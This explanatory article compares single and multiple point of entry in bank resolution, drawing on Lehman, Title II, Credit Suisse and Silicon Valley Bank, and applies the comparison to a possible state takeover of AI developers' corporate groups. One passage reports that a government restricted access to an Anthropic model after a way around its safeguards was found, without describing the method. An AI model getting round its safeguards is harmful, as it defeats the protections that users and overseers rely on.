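# Single versus multiple point of entry: where a state would take control of an AI corporate group

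## What is a point of entry, and why would it matter for an AI company?

A point of entry is the legal entity in a corporate group to which a public authority applies its powers when it takes control of that group. The term comes from bank regulation. A large bank is legally a collection of companies, sometimes hundreds, each with its own property, debts and board, although customers see a single firm. A government therefore has to address an order to one or more of these companies rather than to the bank as a whole, and the order binds only the companies it addresses and whoever they can command.

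The developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are also corporate groups. In 2026 a US president, a senator, some company heads and many commentators have discussed whether the American state should own part or all of them. Anyone carrying out such a plan would have to decide which company in the group the state should enter, a question bank regulators have worked on since 2008.

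### One group, several legal persons

Tarn, an invented AI developer, is made up of three companies, though its staff talk about it as one. Tarn Holdings is a holding company, which means it does almost nothing except own the shares of the other two. Tarn Labs employs the researchers and keeps the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Tarn Ireland signs the contracts with European customers and runs a second copy of the model for them on rented computers. Labs and Ireland are operating subsidiaries, which means they do the group's work under Holdings' control.

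Company law treats each of the three as a separate person that can own things, make contracts, sue and go bankrupt. Lawyers call this separate legal personality, and without it the point of entry would hardly matter. Holdings owns the shares in Labs, but it does not own Labs' computers or employ Labs' researchers. It controls Labs through its votes as a shareholder. Shareholders elect directors, who sit on a company's board and either run the company or appoint those who do, so Holdings can dismiss the board of Labs and install another.

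Suppose a government orders Holdings to hand over the weights. Holdings has no copy, but if the government controls Holdings, it can have Holdings replace the directors of Labs. The new directors can then instruct the managers, who can instruct the engineers who know the passwords. This is a chain of control, the series of legal rights and practical steps linking the entity that a state takes over to the people who can run, stop or move a model. Any link can fail, for example if the engineers resign, or if the owner of the rented computers has a contract that lets it withdraw when Tarn changes hands. An order to Labs itself would skip the first steps, but it would not affect the copy in Ireland, because Labs owns no shares in Tarn Ireland and cannot instruct its directors. Corporate control extends only to the companies that a company owns, and not to its sister companies or its parent.

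Even at the top of the group, owning most of a company may not be enough to control it. Many companies issue more than one class of share, each with its own rights. Suppose outside investors own 90 million Class A shares in Tarn Holdings, with one vote each, and the founders own 10 million Class B shares, with ten votes each. The founders then have 100 million of the 190 million votes, about 53%, with only a tenth of the shares. A government that acquired every Class A share would own 90% of Tarn and could still lose every ordinary vote, including board elections.

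Borders also limit a state's control over a group. A foreign branch is part of the company that opened it, but a foreign subsidiary is a separate entity under the law of the country that chartered it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010) explains that, for banks, the authorities of that country remain responsible for dealing with the subsidiary if it fails. An American order could reach Tarn Ireland through Tarn Holdings' votes, but a direct order would ordinarily have to come from the Irish authorities. The law usually starts from the single company, though legislatures can write laws that address a whole group and courts occasionally disregard the separation between companies.

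### Lehman Brothers and the two strategies

For bank regulators, the question became urgent when Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, collapsed in September 2008. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision counted 2,985 legal entities in the group, in some 50 countries. Fleming and Sarkar, in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, give 209 registered subsidiaries in 21 countries, presumably because they define the group differently. Lehman's business cut across these companies. It could perform a trade in one company and book it in another, and the holding company managed the cash for the rest.

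On 15 September the holding company filed for bankruptcy. Lehman's London investment firm had relied on it for cash, and when the cash stopped, insolvency officials took over. The New York brokerage did not file that day. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept it supplied with cash, and a week later part of its business passed to the British bank Barclays. The two companies shared a parent and a name, but their outcomes differed largely because only the brokerage continued to receive funding. Separate proceedings began under local law in Switzerland, Japan, Singapore, Hong Kong, Germany, Luxembourg, Australia, the Netherlands and Bermuda.

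The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision judged the coordination among these proceedings "limited, at best", mainly because an insolvency official owes duties to the creditors of one entity. Helping a colleague abroad, who is collecting money for the creditors of another, may conflict with those duties, even when each official needs records that the other holds. Coordination was also a problem within the United States, where different parts of the group fell under different laws. Fleming and Sarkar list the Bankruptcy Code for the holding company, a special regime for the brokerage, deposit-insurance law for Lehman's banks and state law for its insurers.

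It is hard to say how much the fragmentation cost. Fleming and Sarkar cite an estimate that the abruptness of the filing destroyed as much as $75 billion of value. They also cite a contrary view that the estate lost little on its derivatives, which make up a large part of that figure. They stress that Lehman had barely planned for bankruptcy and hired bankruptcy lawyers only five days before it filed. The $75 billion doesn't separate losses caused by the group's tangled structure from those caused by bad planning.

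Nobody had picked the holding company as the best place to intervene. It filed first, and the rest of the group came apart under whatever law applied to each piece. Regulators afterwards wanted to make that choice in advance, and they wanted an alternative to bankruptcy. The alternative is resolution, a legal procedure in which a public authority takes control of a firm to keep its vital functions running, outside ordinary bankruptcy. It comes in two basic strategies:

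- Under single point of entry, the authority applies its powers only to the top company, and the companies below stay open under its new control.
- Under multiple point of entry, authorities apply their powers separately to two or more parts of the group, which usually splits it.

The standard account is *Recovery and Resolution Planning for Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2013), guidance from the Financial Stability Board, through which the major economies coordinate financial regulation. The Board considered single entry more suitable for a group that manages its money and risk centrally, and multiple entry more suitable for one whose parts could survive alone. It also said that an authority might combine the two approaches by splitting a group into regional blocs and then entering each bloc at its own top company.

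The Financial Stability Board had cross-border banking groups in mind, so its definition of multiple point of entry involves two or more national authorities. With an AI developer, a single government might enter two companies in its own country, each by a separate order. It seems sensible to call that multiple point of entry too, because the outcome depends on how many companies are entered and what each of them holds.

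### The 2026 debate on taking over AI developers

The argument about AI in Washington has moved from whether to regulate it towards who owns it, according to *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, a critical account from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. A public commission would use the stock's voting rights to block decisions that hurt Americans, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. On 5 June President Trump said that the government might take stakes in developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been pitching a government stake to officials well before that, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *MAGA hates AI,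 but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, and Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) relayed a newspaper report that the company had discussed giving up 5%. Schneier and Sanders (2026) go much further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposing to turn both developers into public agencies if they fail financially (this Sanders is Nathan, not the senator). Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that oligarchs should not hold what he considers a weapon of mass destruction. Opponents include David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, who warned that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of corporations and government. Adam Thierer argues for private development in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saying that central control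 would smother newcomers and breed "politicization and cronyism". Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, whom Leddy quotes in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, objects that a government cannot regulate a company neutrally while owning part of it.

Most of these people refer to firms by their everyday names. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, writes of the stock of "OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other companies", which is natural in an opinion article but leaves open which entity would issue the stock. Schneier and Sanders come closer to describing a structure. They would divide each developer into a research side, which the state would manage like a national laboratory, and a computing side, which would operate like a water or power utility. But these are functions, and each may not have its own company. If one entity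 does the research and another owns the computers, the state might need two points of entry. If one entity does both, the state could enter once and divide the business afterwards. If an outside firm owns the computers, taking control of the developer will not bring them under state control, whatever use the developer's contract allows.

The smaller equity stakes under discussion would be investments, not nationalisation. A share gives its holder rights against the company that issued it, but a few per cent of the shares rarely gives much control. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) puts a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company at $60 billion. Such a stake would give the government a financial interest in the company's growth, but unless some special right came with it, the government could not use it to decide whether the company trains or releases a model.

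U.S. Senator Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, is the main exception to this vagueness. It defines the companies that would owe the tax and would take shares from each class in proportion. In a group that also has other businesses, it would apply only to the AI business, after the group has split that business off.

A government may want control over an AI company's systems rather than ownership of the company. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* frames the issue as who has custody of the systems, who can authorize their release, and who has the final say over their use. In its example, the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, without acquiring any shares. It reportedly did so after Amazon's cloud business alerted officials to a way around the model's safeguards. A company outside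 Anthropic apparently prompted the restriction, which suggests that a map of who owns whom will miss some of the parties that can influence government action.

The comparison with banks also has a large gap, because the AI case need not involve insolvency. A bank authority steps in because the bank is failing, and that failure provides much of the legal basis for its actions. Losses have wiped out the shareholders' money, so the authority can write off their shares and turn debts into new ones, which regulators call bail-in. Schneier and Sanders do start from financial collapse, but The Cairo Review considers other triggers most likely to push Washington towards a takeover: a model that crosses a recognised threshold of danger, a training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. A developer could be highly profitable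 when any of these happened. Its shares would then be worth a great deal, and a state that wanted them would have to buy them, tax them away or expropriate them. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* notes that the companies or their shareholders might challenge the Sanders bill on constitutional grounds.

The purpose of taking control may also differ. Bank resolution is meant to keep a bank's vital functions going, and single point of entry is appealing because it leaves the operating subsidiaries open. A government alarmed by a model might instead want the subsidiary that runs it shut down within the hour.

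Few publications apply the two strategies to AI groups. The Financial Stability Board developed its guidance for banks and said only that some aspects might suit the "non-bank sector", most likely meaning insurers and other financial firms. Any answer about OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic is therefore an inference from bank practice and from how each group has arranged its companies, shares and contracts.

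## How do the two strategies work in a failing bank group?

In the simplest case, a bank fails when it loses more money than its owners put in. Someone else then has to bear the rest of the loss, and the authorities want customers to be able to keep using the bank with little disruption. Single and multiple point of entry are two ways of arranging this. Which one works depends largely on which company in the group has borrowed from outside investors. The following example of a small invented group illustrates why, with all figures in billions of dollars.

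A parent company owns two banks, A and B. Bank A has assets of 200, mostly loans to customers. It funded them with 145 of deposits, 35 borrowed from the parent and 20 of equity, which is what would remain for the owner if A sold its assets and repaid its debts. Bank B has assets of 100, funded with 85 of deposits, 5 borrowed from the parent and 10 of equity. The parent has no business of its own. It holds equity of 20 in A and 10 in B, plus loans of 35 to A and 5 to B, for a total of 70. It raised this money from outside investors, with 30 coming from shareholders and 40 from bondholders.

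Then A loses 35 on bad loans. Its assets fall to 165 while its debts stay at 180, so its equity is gone and it owes 15 more than it owns. Bank B is healthy, but it shares an owner and probably a name with A, and its depositors may withdraw their money before finding out how separate the two banks are.

### Single point of entry, step by step

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits at American banks and takes over banks that fail. It could not take over their parent companies until 2010, when Congress gave it that power in Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform of financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The FDIC's *Resolution of Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2013) was its first detailed account of how it would use the power. Its *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) adds a decade of further planning.

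Ordinary bankruptcy remains the first choice for a failing parent. Before Title II can be used instead, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's must normally recommend it. The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the President, must then find, among other things, that the company is failing and that its bankruptcy would seriously damage American financial stability. If the parent's directors refuse consent, a federal court has 24 hours to review the decision. The court may consider only whether the Secretary acted arbitrarily in finding that the parent is a financial company and that it is in default or close to it. The FDIC would like to begin on a Friday, after American markets close, so that it has the weekend to work.

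The FDIC becomes receiver of the parent only. A receiver takes charge of a failed firm's property, and under Title II the FDIC also acquires the powers of the parent's shareholders, directors and officers. It now holds the parent's shares in banks A and B. Neither bank enters any proceeding, so each keeps its deposits and contracts.

Next the FDIC charters a bridge company, a temporary company under its control, and transfers the parent's shares in the two banks, its loans to them and any cash to the new company. The FDIC does not need the consent of a court, a customer or another regulator. It also transfers some of the parent's debts, chiefly debts backed by collateral and bills from essential suppliers. Shareholders and ordinary bondholders are left with claims against the parent, which remains in receivership and no longer owns much. In the example, the bridge company takes over all of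 the parent's investments and owes none of the 40.

A new board and chief executive take over the bridge company, and the FDIC has a roster of vetted candidates for these posts. By law it must remove the directors and officers responsible for the failure, but it expects to retain nearly everyone else, and most of the banks' own staff would carry on as before. The bridge company's managers run the business day to day, while the FDIC keeps control of the largest decisions, such as removing directors, selling major parts of the group and approving the restructuring plan. The FDIC's control over A and B therefore depends on the ordinary rights of an owner.

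Bank A still owes 180 and has assets of 165. The bridge company now forgives its loan of 35, which cuts A's debts to the 145 of deposits and gives it equity of 20 again. No cash changes hands. Regulators describe this as passing losses up and capital down, because the parent's investments lose value and A recovers the equity that its supervisors and customers expect it to have. Forgiving the loan costs the bridge company less than 35. If depositors rank ahead of the parent, A could have repaid only 20, so the bridge company has swapped a loan worth 20 for shares worth 20.

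A bank with enough equity can still run out of cash if depositors and lenders leave. The FDIC expects the repaired group to borrow privately, but if it can't, Title II provides a Treasury credit line called the Orderly Liquidation Fund. At first the FDIC can draw up to 10% of the group's total assets, which would be about 30 in the example. Once the Treasury has approved a repayment plan, the limit becomes 90% of the fair value of the assets available for repayment. The fund may not absorb losses, so if the group cannot repay, the FDIC must collect the shortfall from other large financial companies.

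Derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something like an interest rate or a share price, pose a separate danger because they often let one side cancel if the other side's parent fails. If many counterparties did so at once, they could set off a fire sale even at a healthy subsidiary. Title II makes counterparties wait one business day before cancelling. If the FDIC moves the parent's guarantees to the bridge company in that time, they can no longer cancel on the grounds that the parent failed. It was unclear whether this would hold for contracts under foreign law, so in 2017 regulators required the largest banks to write similar limits into the contracts themselves. The FDIC says the banks have also changed their agreements with key suppliers so that a supplier cannot leave merely because the group has entered resolution.

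Bail-in, which turns creditors into owners, comes near the end. Creditors of the old parent have at least 90 days to file claims, and the FDIC generally has up to 180 days to rule on each one. Independent experts estimate the group's value. A successor to the bridge company then issues new shares and bonds, and the receivership gives these to the old creditors in their legal order of priority. In the example, both banks stay open throughout, and 35 of value remains: equity of 20 in A and 10 in B, and the loan of 5 to B. The parent's shareholders rank last and lose all 30. Its bondholders, who had lent 40, receive securities worth 35, so they lose 5 and now own the group.

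In 2013, the FDIC gave a larger example, an imaginary firm called ABC Universal Holdings that loses up to $155 billion. Shareholders lose their entire $128 billion, and subordinated bondholders, who had agreed to rank behind other lenders, lose their entire $15 billion. The remaining $12 billion falls on senior bondholders with claims of $120 billion, who receive $100 billion in new shares and $8 billion in new debt. Because nobody can value a large bank precisely during a crisis, the FDIC would also issue warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, so that creditors who lost money gain something if the valuation turns out too low.

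In 2013 the FDIC hoped to finish within six to nine months, but by 2024 it expected at least nine. The law gives a bridge company two years, with up to three one-year extensions. In that time the FDIC may sell subsidiaries, break them up or wind them down, because it wants whatever emerges to be small enough for ordinary bankruptcy if it fails again. The promise that subsidiaries will stay open therefore covers only the first weeks and months, and some may not survive the restructuring. Some foreign authorities plan to convert the existing parent's debts at or near the moment of failure, without using a bridge company.

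### How much the parent can absorb

The procedure works only if the parent's investors can bear the loss. Regulators use the term "loss-absorbing capacity" for the shares and long-term debt that an authority can write off or convert without closing the business. Since 2017 the Federal Reserve has required the largest American banks to hold a minimum amount of it at the parent. Mayer's *Dangerous Defects in Resolution Planning for Global Systemically Important Banks* puts the minimum at 18% of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones. Roughly a third of that minimum must be long-term debt.

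The same rule requires a "clean" holding company, which may not borrow short-term from outsiders and faces restrictions on its derivatives and on the guarantees it gives for its subsidiaries' debts. Short-term lenders can refuse to renew their loans at the first sign of trouble, whereas the holder of a ten-year bond has to wait for repayment. A clean holding company also has fewer kinds of creditor, which makes it easier to impose losses on them without harming its subsidiary banks.

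The losses may still be too large for the parent to absorb. Suppose A had lost 60 instead of 35. After the parent forgave its loan, A would still owe depositors 5 more than it had, and would need 25 to bring its equity back to 20. The parent's remaining investments, all in B, are worth only 15. The FDIC accepts that it would then have to put the worst-hit subsidiaries into their own receiverships, with losses for their creditors and possibly for depositors above the insurance limit. An American broker or bank might also enter its own proceeding while the parent was in Title II, or a foreign authority might take over a subsidiary in its own country. Single point of entry can therefore turn into multiple point of entry partway through a crisis.

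### Multiple point of entry, step by step

The invented group needs different financing for multiple point of entry. Bank A has the same 200 of assets but borrowed its 35 directly from outside bondholders. The parent has 35 of assets, made up of equity of 20 in A, equity of 10 in B and its loan of 5 to B. It raised 30 of this from shareholders and only 5 from bondholders.

Under multiple point of entry, the authorities decide beforehand which companies they might enter and plan for each one separately. They can use different methods for different companies. According to the Financial Stability Board, one part of a group might go through a bail-in while another is moved to a bridge company, sold or wound down.

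When A loses 35, its authority enters A itself. There is no loan from the parent to forgive. The authority first writes off A's equity of 20, which belonged to the parent. It then takes the remaining 15 of the loss from A's bondholders and converts the 20 they are still owed into shares. A now has assets of 165, deposits of 145 and equity of 20, and its former bondholders own it. The parent still has 15, all invested in B, and owes 5. Its shareholders have lost 20 of their 30, but the parent survives and keeps B.

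| | Single point of entry | Multiple point of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who lent A the 35 | The parent | Outside bondholders |
| Company the authority enters | The parent | Bank A |
| Loss to the parent's shareholders | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Loss to the parent's bondholders | 5 of 40 | 0 of 5 |
| Loss to A's bondholders | A has none | 15 of 35 |
| Owners of A afterwards | The parent's former bondholders | A's former bondholders |
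| The group afterwards | A and B together | A leaves, the parent keeps B |

In both cases the loss is 35 and depositors lose nothing. The parent's shareholders do better under multiple entry because they can't lose more in A than the parent invested there. Under single entry, the parent has also put borrowed money into A, so A's failure costs the shareholders their stake in the healthy bank too.

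The authority in this example has entered only one company, but the plan is still a multiple-entry plan because B has its own investors and its own route into resolution, which it would have used if it had also failed. If several parts of the group fail together, their authorities have to coordinate. Otherwise, one may act first and take assets that another needs.

Bank A also has to function outside the group. Before the bail-in, it may have used the parent's computers, legal department and access to payment systems, and the parent has less reason to provide these once it no longer owns A. The Financial Stability Board therefore wants authorities to plan the change of ownership and the separation in advance, including how A would keep its essential services.

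When American banks plan for multiple entry, they assume the parent fails too. The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Guidance for Resolution Plan Submissions of Domestic Triennial Full Filers* (2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the parent files for bankruptcy, the insured bank goes to the FDIC under deposit-insurance law, and the other companies enter whatever procedure fits their type of business. Michael Hsu, then acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, called Lehman Brothers an example of multiple point of entry, according to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' briefings. Lehman's failure did involve multiple proceedings, but it lacked the preparation that these banks' plans are meant to provide.

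### What has to be in place beforehand

The Financial Stability Board's 2013 guidance set out preconditions for both strategies. For single entry, the top company needs enough loss-absorbing capacity to cover losses in all the subsidiaries that are to stay open. If other banks, insurers and pension funds hold most of its bonds, writing them off may simply spread the damage to those institutions.

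Subsidiaries must also be able to pass their losses up to the parent, usually by having borrowed from it on terms that rank behind their outside creditors. If the parent's loan ranked level with A's other debts, those creditors might have to share the loss, which single entry is meant to prevent. Money the parent owes A can also cause trouble. If A could set that debt off against its loan from the parent, less of the loan would be left to forgive.

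Cooperation from foreign authorities is harder to arrange. If B were in another country, its regulator might fear that the home authority would take B's funds to save A, and might seize B's assets or begin a separate proceeding first. The Board wants home authorities to assure their foreign counterparts that capital and cash will reach local subsidiaries, and it wants those counterparts to state when they would hold back. It helps if the parent has already lent money to the local subsidiary, because the local regulator then knows the loan is there to absorb losses. The FDIC notes that some foreign authorities, including the British, require American banks' subsidiaries to have such funding. Both countries also need adequate resolution laws, and either those laws or the contracts themselves must stop counterparties from cancelling merely because the parent has failed.

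The preconditions for multiple entry are mostly about making the group's companies independent of each other. Each company that an authority might enter needs loss-absorbing capacity for itself and for the companies below it, unless the authority could wind that company up without hurting the rest of the group. It should also be able to fund itself, manage its own risks and produce its own accounts. Companies in the group should lend to each other on the terms an outsider would get, and should give each other few guarantees. The Financial Stability Board suggests putting shared services in a separate company with enough money of its own to keep serving both halves of the group after a split.

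A highly integrated bank would struggle to meet these conditions, which helps explain why the Board favours single entry for such groups. The FDIC chose single entry for the same reason. Large American groups consist of hundreds or thousands of companies that share funding and services, and a business line often runs across several of them. An authority that entered one of these companies could bring down the others. Single entry is also simpler to administer and lets the FDIC rely on the failed firm's own staff and systems.

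The Financial Stability Board nevertheless writes that there is "no binary choice between the two approaches", and it counts the mixed, bloc-by-bloc approach as multiple entry. Authorities may ask a group to reorganise to suit one of the strategies, and they should have a fallback for losses that exceed what the top company can absorb. Giving subsidiaries plenty of capital and cash of their own helps under either strategy. It makes them easier to separate and, as the FDIC points out, easier to keep running while the parent is in resolution.

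Gould (2026), in *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould*, objects that American regulators have used supposedly non-binding guidance to make banks reorganise their companies and hold more capital and cash. Gould, the current Comptroller of the Currency, has drafted resolution plans himself and thinks the models behind them depend heavily on assumptions. He questions whether the regulators' demands were lawful and worthwhile, but his objection also shows how much of the work for single entry takes place years before any failure.

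### Which banks use which strategy

All eight American banks that regulators class as globally systemic plan for single point of entry, and the FDIC says they had all adopted it by 2019. They are JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo, Bank of New York Mellon and State Street. Mayer lists the first four among the early adopters and says that Wells Fargo and Bank of New York Mellon switched after regulators rejected their original plans for multiple entry. The law requires the banks to write these plans for an ordinary bankruptcy of the parent. The FDIC expects to use the same strategy if it has to act under Title II.

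Most authorities abroad have also settled on single entry for closely integrated global banks. They use multiple entry for groups whose subsidiaries have separate managers and funding in different countries. HSBC and Santander have long been the usual examples of such groups.

Large regional banks in the United States are more divided. JD Supra explains that some have leaned towards multiple entry because nearly all their assets are in the insured bank, which the FDIC can take over directly. Hsu wanted them to adopt single entry so that the government would have an alternative to selling a failed regional bank to one of the largest banks, but the FDIC considers most of them better suited to receivership for the bank and bankruptcy for the parent. In August 2024 the Federal Reserve and FDIC said that each firm could choose its own strategy.

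No authority has yet used Title II. Martin Gruenberg, who chaired the FDIC when it published its 2024 account, said that until such a resolution had succeeded with a large American bank, "there will be questions as to whether it can be done" (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). Gould is more sceptical about resolution plans in general and notes that neither Credit Suisse nor Silicon Valley Bank followed its own. The FDIC is reviewing several of its resolution rules and expects to discuss changes to the banks' plans with the Federal Reserve, according to *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters*.

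### Will the parent's money reach the bank?

Rescuing A was easy in the first example because the parent had lent it 35 and could forgive the loan. Suppose instead that the parent had lent all 40 to B, and that A had taken 180 of deposits. A loses 35 and is again 15 short. Even if an authority wrote off every bond the parent had issued, A would still be 15 short, because it owed the parent nothing. The parent would have to move money from B to A.

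This is the main criticism made by Mayer, a lawyer at Kramer Levin. He imagines a debt-free parent whose bank loses more than $100 billion when interest rates rise, while its brokerage makes $100 billion from the same rise. The group has lost little, but the bank fails unless something obliges the parent to move the brokerage's gain to it. Wilmarth, in *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise*, likewise argues that imposing losses on the parent's investors will not supply the resources the group needs.

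The eight large American banks have tried to deal with this through secured support agreements, contracts in which the parent promises money to its main subsidiaries and pledges assets as collateral. Mayer considers the agreements defective. The public descriptions suggest that the parties can amend them without regulators' prior approval. The descriptions don't disclose the amount of collateral or any rule to stop managers from moving it from the insured bank to another subsidiary. Some of the promises have no collateral, so a bankrupt parent could break them. As far as Mayer can tell, the FDIC could enforce the bank's rights only by first putting the bank into receivership, which single entry is supposed to avoid. Depositors who cannot see the support also have little reason to leave their money in the bank.

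Mayer proposes that the Federal Reserve and the FDIC use their reviews of the banks' plans to demand better agreements, with public collateral and a right for regulators to enforce them. The agreements are not public, so he infers their terms from descriptions, and the real terms may be tighter. Regulators also receive confidential sections of the plans that he cannot see.

Adam Levitin disagrees with Mayer. He assumes that the agreements would hold in bankruptcy and that no parent would abandon its bank, because the bank is too large a share of the group's value. Mayer replies that Goldman Sachs's bank accounts for only a fraction of the firm. This is a good answer for Goldman Sachs but a weaker one for a group that consists mostly of its bank. Michael Ohlrogge, Edward Janger and Howell Jackson, three law professors who commented on Mayer's drafts, also still disagree with him on some points.

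The FDIC has not replied to Mayer directly, but its 2024 account addresses some of the same issues. The FDIC would first use resources already in the subsidiaries, for example by forgiving loans from the parent, and would then send them whatever cash and securities the parent had left. Under Title II it would also control the bridge company's board, so the old managers could not direct the money elsewhere. This approach answers part of the criticism, but it would not help if the parent had too little to send, and it would not apply in an ordinary bankruptcy, where the parent's managers keep much more control. Mayer also sees defects in the FDIC's Title II powers.

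Regulators accept that writing off the parent's bonds is not enough by itself. Mayer quotes a 2015 Federal Reserve document saying that losses must pass first from the subsidiary to the parent and then from the parent to its investors. In 2023 the agencies proposed requiring certain large insured banks to issue a minimum amount of long-term debt, some of it within the group. They had not finished that rule by August 2024.

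## What has happened when states entered real corporate groups?

No authority has yet used single point of entry to resolve a global bank, although Switzerland came close with Credit Suisse in March 2023. That same month, American and British authorities separately took over two parts of the Silicon Valley Bank group, while its parent went into bankruptcy. Two other interventions had more to do with foreign ownership than bank failure. Germany has controlled two subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft since 2022, and in 2025 a Dutch minister and a Dutch court intervened at Nexperia, a chipmaker with a Chinese owner.

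### Credit Suisse: a bail-in that nobody carried out

FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had planned for single point of entry at Credit Suisse, with a bail-in at the holding company. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) describes how close FINMA came to carrying out this plan.

Credit Suisse was short of trust and cash more than capital. In October 2022 its clients and trading partners withdrew as much as 12 to 15 billion Swiss francs a day, but the bank could cover the withdrawals from its large stock of easily sold assets. A second run began on 15 March 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank failed in California, and Credit Suisse asked the Swiss National Bank for 50 billion francs in short-term loans. Its capital still exceeded the regulatory minimum, but by 19 March FINMA considered the bank no longer viable because it was running out of cash.

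The bail-in of Credit Suisse was ready that Sunday. FINMA had begun intensive crisis work the previous summer. It had valued the bank twice and reduced the time it needed to launch a resolution to five days. Foreign regulators had received near-final documents on the Saturday and said they would support the plan. Shareholders and holders of Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which absorb losses before other bonds do, would have lost everything. FINMA would have converted the bank's remaining bail-in bonds into new shares and brought in new managers. On Monday morning the bank would have reopened with core capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets and a credit line of 100 billion francs from the central bank.

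The authorities instead arranged for UBS to buy Credit Suisse. The government used an emergency decree to suspend the right of both banks' shareholders to vote on the merger. Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs. The government agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets once UBS had borne the first 5 billion, and the central bank provided two credit lines of up to 100 billion each. FINMA also ordered Credit Suisse to write off AT1 bonds with a face value of about 16 billion francs. This reversed the usual order of losses, because the AT1 holders got nothing even though shareholders were partly compensated.

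The state removed the shareholders' veto, and a private buyer took over the whole group, including its foreign subsidiaries. Strictly speaking, the state did not enter any company. The Board considers the support for those foreign operations one of the merits of the outcome.

The plan ran into more difficulty with foreign investors than with foreign subsidiaries. American investors held a significant portion of Credit Suisse's bail-in bonds, and American securities law protects them whatever the currency of the bond or the law that governs it. It treats the conversion of a bond into a share as a sale. The company must therefore either register the new shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which requires a prospectus and updated accounts, or qualify for an exemption. The likeliest exemption has three conditions:

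- The company that issued the bonds must also issue the new shares.
- Only existing bondholders may receive the shares.
- The company may not pay anyone to persuade bondholders to take part.

The SEC does not confirm exemptions in advance, so Credit Suisse would have had to rely on an opinion from its American lawyers. Even with an exemption, anti-fraud rules might have required it to tell investors how the resolution had changed its finances. SEC staff thought a bank would struggle to produce this disclosure over a weekend unless it had prepared beforehand.

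FINMA had found an approach that it expected to comply with both Swiss and American law, and the Board doesn't give securities law as the reason for choosing the sale. The sale also had to comply with securities law. UBS had to file a prospectus with the SEC for the shares it gave to Credit Suisse's shareholders, and the deal took almost three months to close. The sale and a bail-in probably differed in timing, since a bail-in has to produce a credible bank by Monday morning, whereas UBS could reassure customers before the legal work was finished.

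UBS has since absorbed Credit Suisse. Credit Suisse had repaid the government-backed loans by the end of May 2023, and UBS gave up the loss guarantee that August. The legal dispute over the write-off of the AT1 bonds has lasted longer. In October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court held that the write-off had lacked a sufficient legal basis, and FINMA appealed.

### Silicon Valley Bank: three companies, three procedures

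Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology start-ups and held their cash. It belonged to a holding company, SVB Financial Group, and had a British subsidiary with its own banking licence. At the end of 2022 the bank had about $209 billion of assets and $192 billion of deposits, a large share of them above the deposit insurance limit. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of about $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were due to withdraw another $100 billion.

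California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March and appointed the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC used its ordinary powers over failed banks, not the newer Title II powers over holding companies. It moved the business to a bridge bank and, with emergency approval from the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, protected every deposit, including those above the insurance limit. First Citizens Bank bought most of the business about two weeks later.

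The receivership gave the FDIC the bank's loans, branches and systems. Silicon Valley Bank also owned the British subsidiary, but the British authorities were responsible for dealing with the subsidiary's failure. The Bank of England sold it to HSBC for £1 on 13 March, before First Citizens had agreed to buy any of the American business. British customers could use their accounts that morning without waiting for the American sale, because the subsidiary was a separate company with its own deposits and loans.

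The parent remained outside both procedures. SVB Financial Group filed for bankruptcy on 17 March, still owning an investment bank and a business that managed venture funds, which it later sold. It also had about $2 billion of its own cash on deposit at Silicon Valley Bank. The FDIC withheld this money, saying that it might have claims against the parent, for instance over how the group's managers had run the bank, and that it could set these off against the deposit. The parent argued that the authorities' promise to protect all depositors covered it too, and sued for about $1.9 billion. A trust acting for its creditors later took over the claim.

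A week earlier, the same executives had been running both companies. Once the FDIC controlled the bank and the parent's managers answered to a bankruptcy court, each side had to protect its own creditors and had reason to fight over the same cash. Lehman's insolvency officials had faced this conflict in 2008. If the FDIC had also taken control of the parent under Title II, it would have controlled both sides of the dispute, although the parent's creditors could still have objected. But Title II requires a threat to American financial stability, and the parent's other businesses were so small that closing them would hardly have posed one.

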